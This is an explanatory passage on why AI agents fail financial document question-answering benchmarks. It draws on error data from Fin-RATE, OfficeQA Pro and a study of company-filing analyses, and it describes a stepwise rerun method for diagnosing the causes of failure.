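| *Fin-RATE* | Separate types for unit and scale errors and for small numerical errors | A label counts if any one of three judges assigns it |

Misread digits affected 56% of answers on very blurry scans and 7% on clear ones. On clear scans, the ten agents failed an average of 54% of attempts, so misread digits can explain at most about 13% of those failures. Most must have other causes, such as running out of time, choosing the wrong row or using the wrong source.

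Chen and colleagues' failure data come from long analyses of company filings, on which six models passed between 19.4% and 66.4% of tasks. A judge applied six broad checks to each failed answer:

| Fault | Share of failed answers |
|---|---|
| Unsupported facts or inferences | 85.9% |
| Internal inconsistency | 64.8% |
| Unmet requirements | 57.2% |
| Scope or period | 37.6% |
| Computation or units | 32.6% |
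| Professional concept | 29.6% |

The shares add up to 308%, so the average failed answer had about three of these faults. Correcting every computation and unit error would fix at most 32.6% of the failed answers, and probably far fewer, since these errors rarely occurred alone. However, a figure from the wrong year would probably count under scope or period, even though it is a wrong-cell error when both years are in the same table.

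*Fin-RATE* points to the same difficulty with periods. It has 7,500 questions and sorts errors into 13 types under four headings: retrieval, generation, financial reasoning and comprehension. Across 17 models, accuracy dropped by 18.60% when questions moved from a single document to several years of one company's filings, and by 14.35% when they compared companies. The researchers link these drops to models mixing up one year or company with another and inventing comparisons. A test made up only of single-document lookups would miss many of these errors.

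Comparing two of the four conditions in *OfficeQA Pro* gives a rough estimate of how many failures come from finding and parsing documents. Agents failed 65.9% of questions on average when given the whole archive as PDFs, and 40.4% when given the right pages as parsed text. So about 39% of the failures disappeared when agents no longer had to find the pages or read the PDFs. The other 61% include early rounding and wrong formulas, but also values from the wrong cell, charts missing from the parsed text, and errors the parser introduced.

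An evaluator can get a clearer answer by rerunning the failed questions with more help each time:

| The agent first succeeds when it has | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|
| The right pages | Search, or choice of the wrong edition |
| A table that a person has checked against the scan | Parsing or misread digits |
| The names of the right row, column and period | Wrong-cell error |
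| The required formula and unit | Method or unit error |
| The input values, already converted | Copying or unit conversion |

If the model still fails with the converted values, the remaining possible causes are errors in arithmetic, rounding or the answer key. The model will get some questions right on a second attempt by chance, so the evaluator should also rerun them without extra help and repeat each condition several times.
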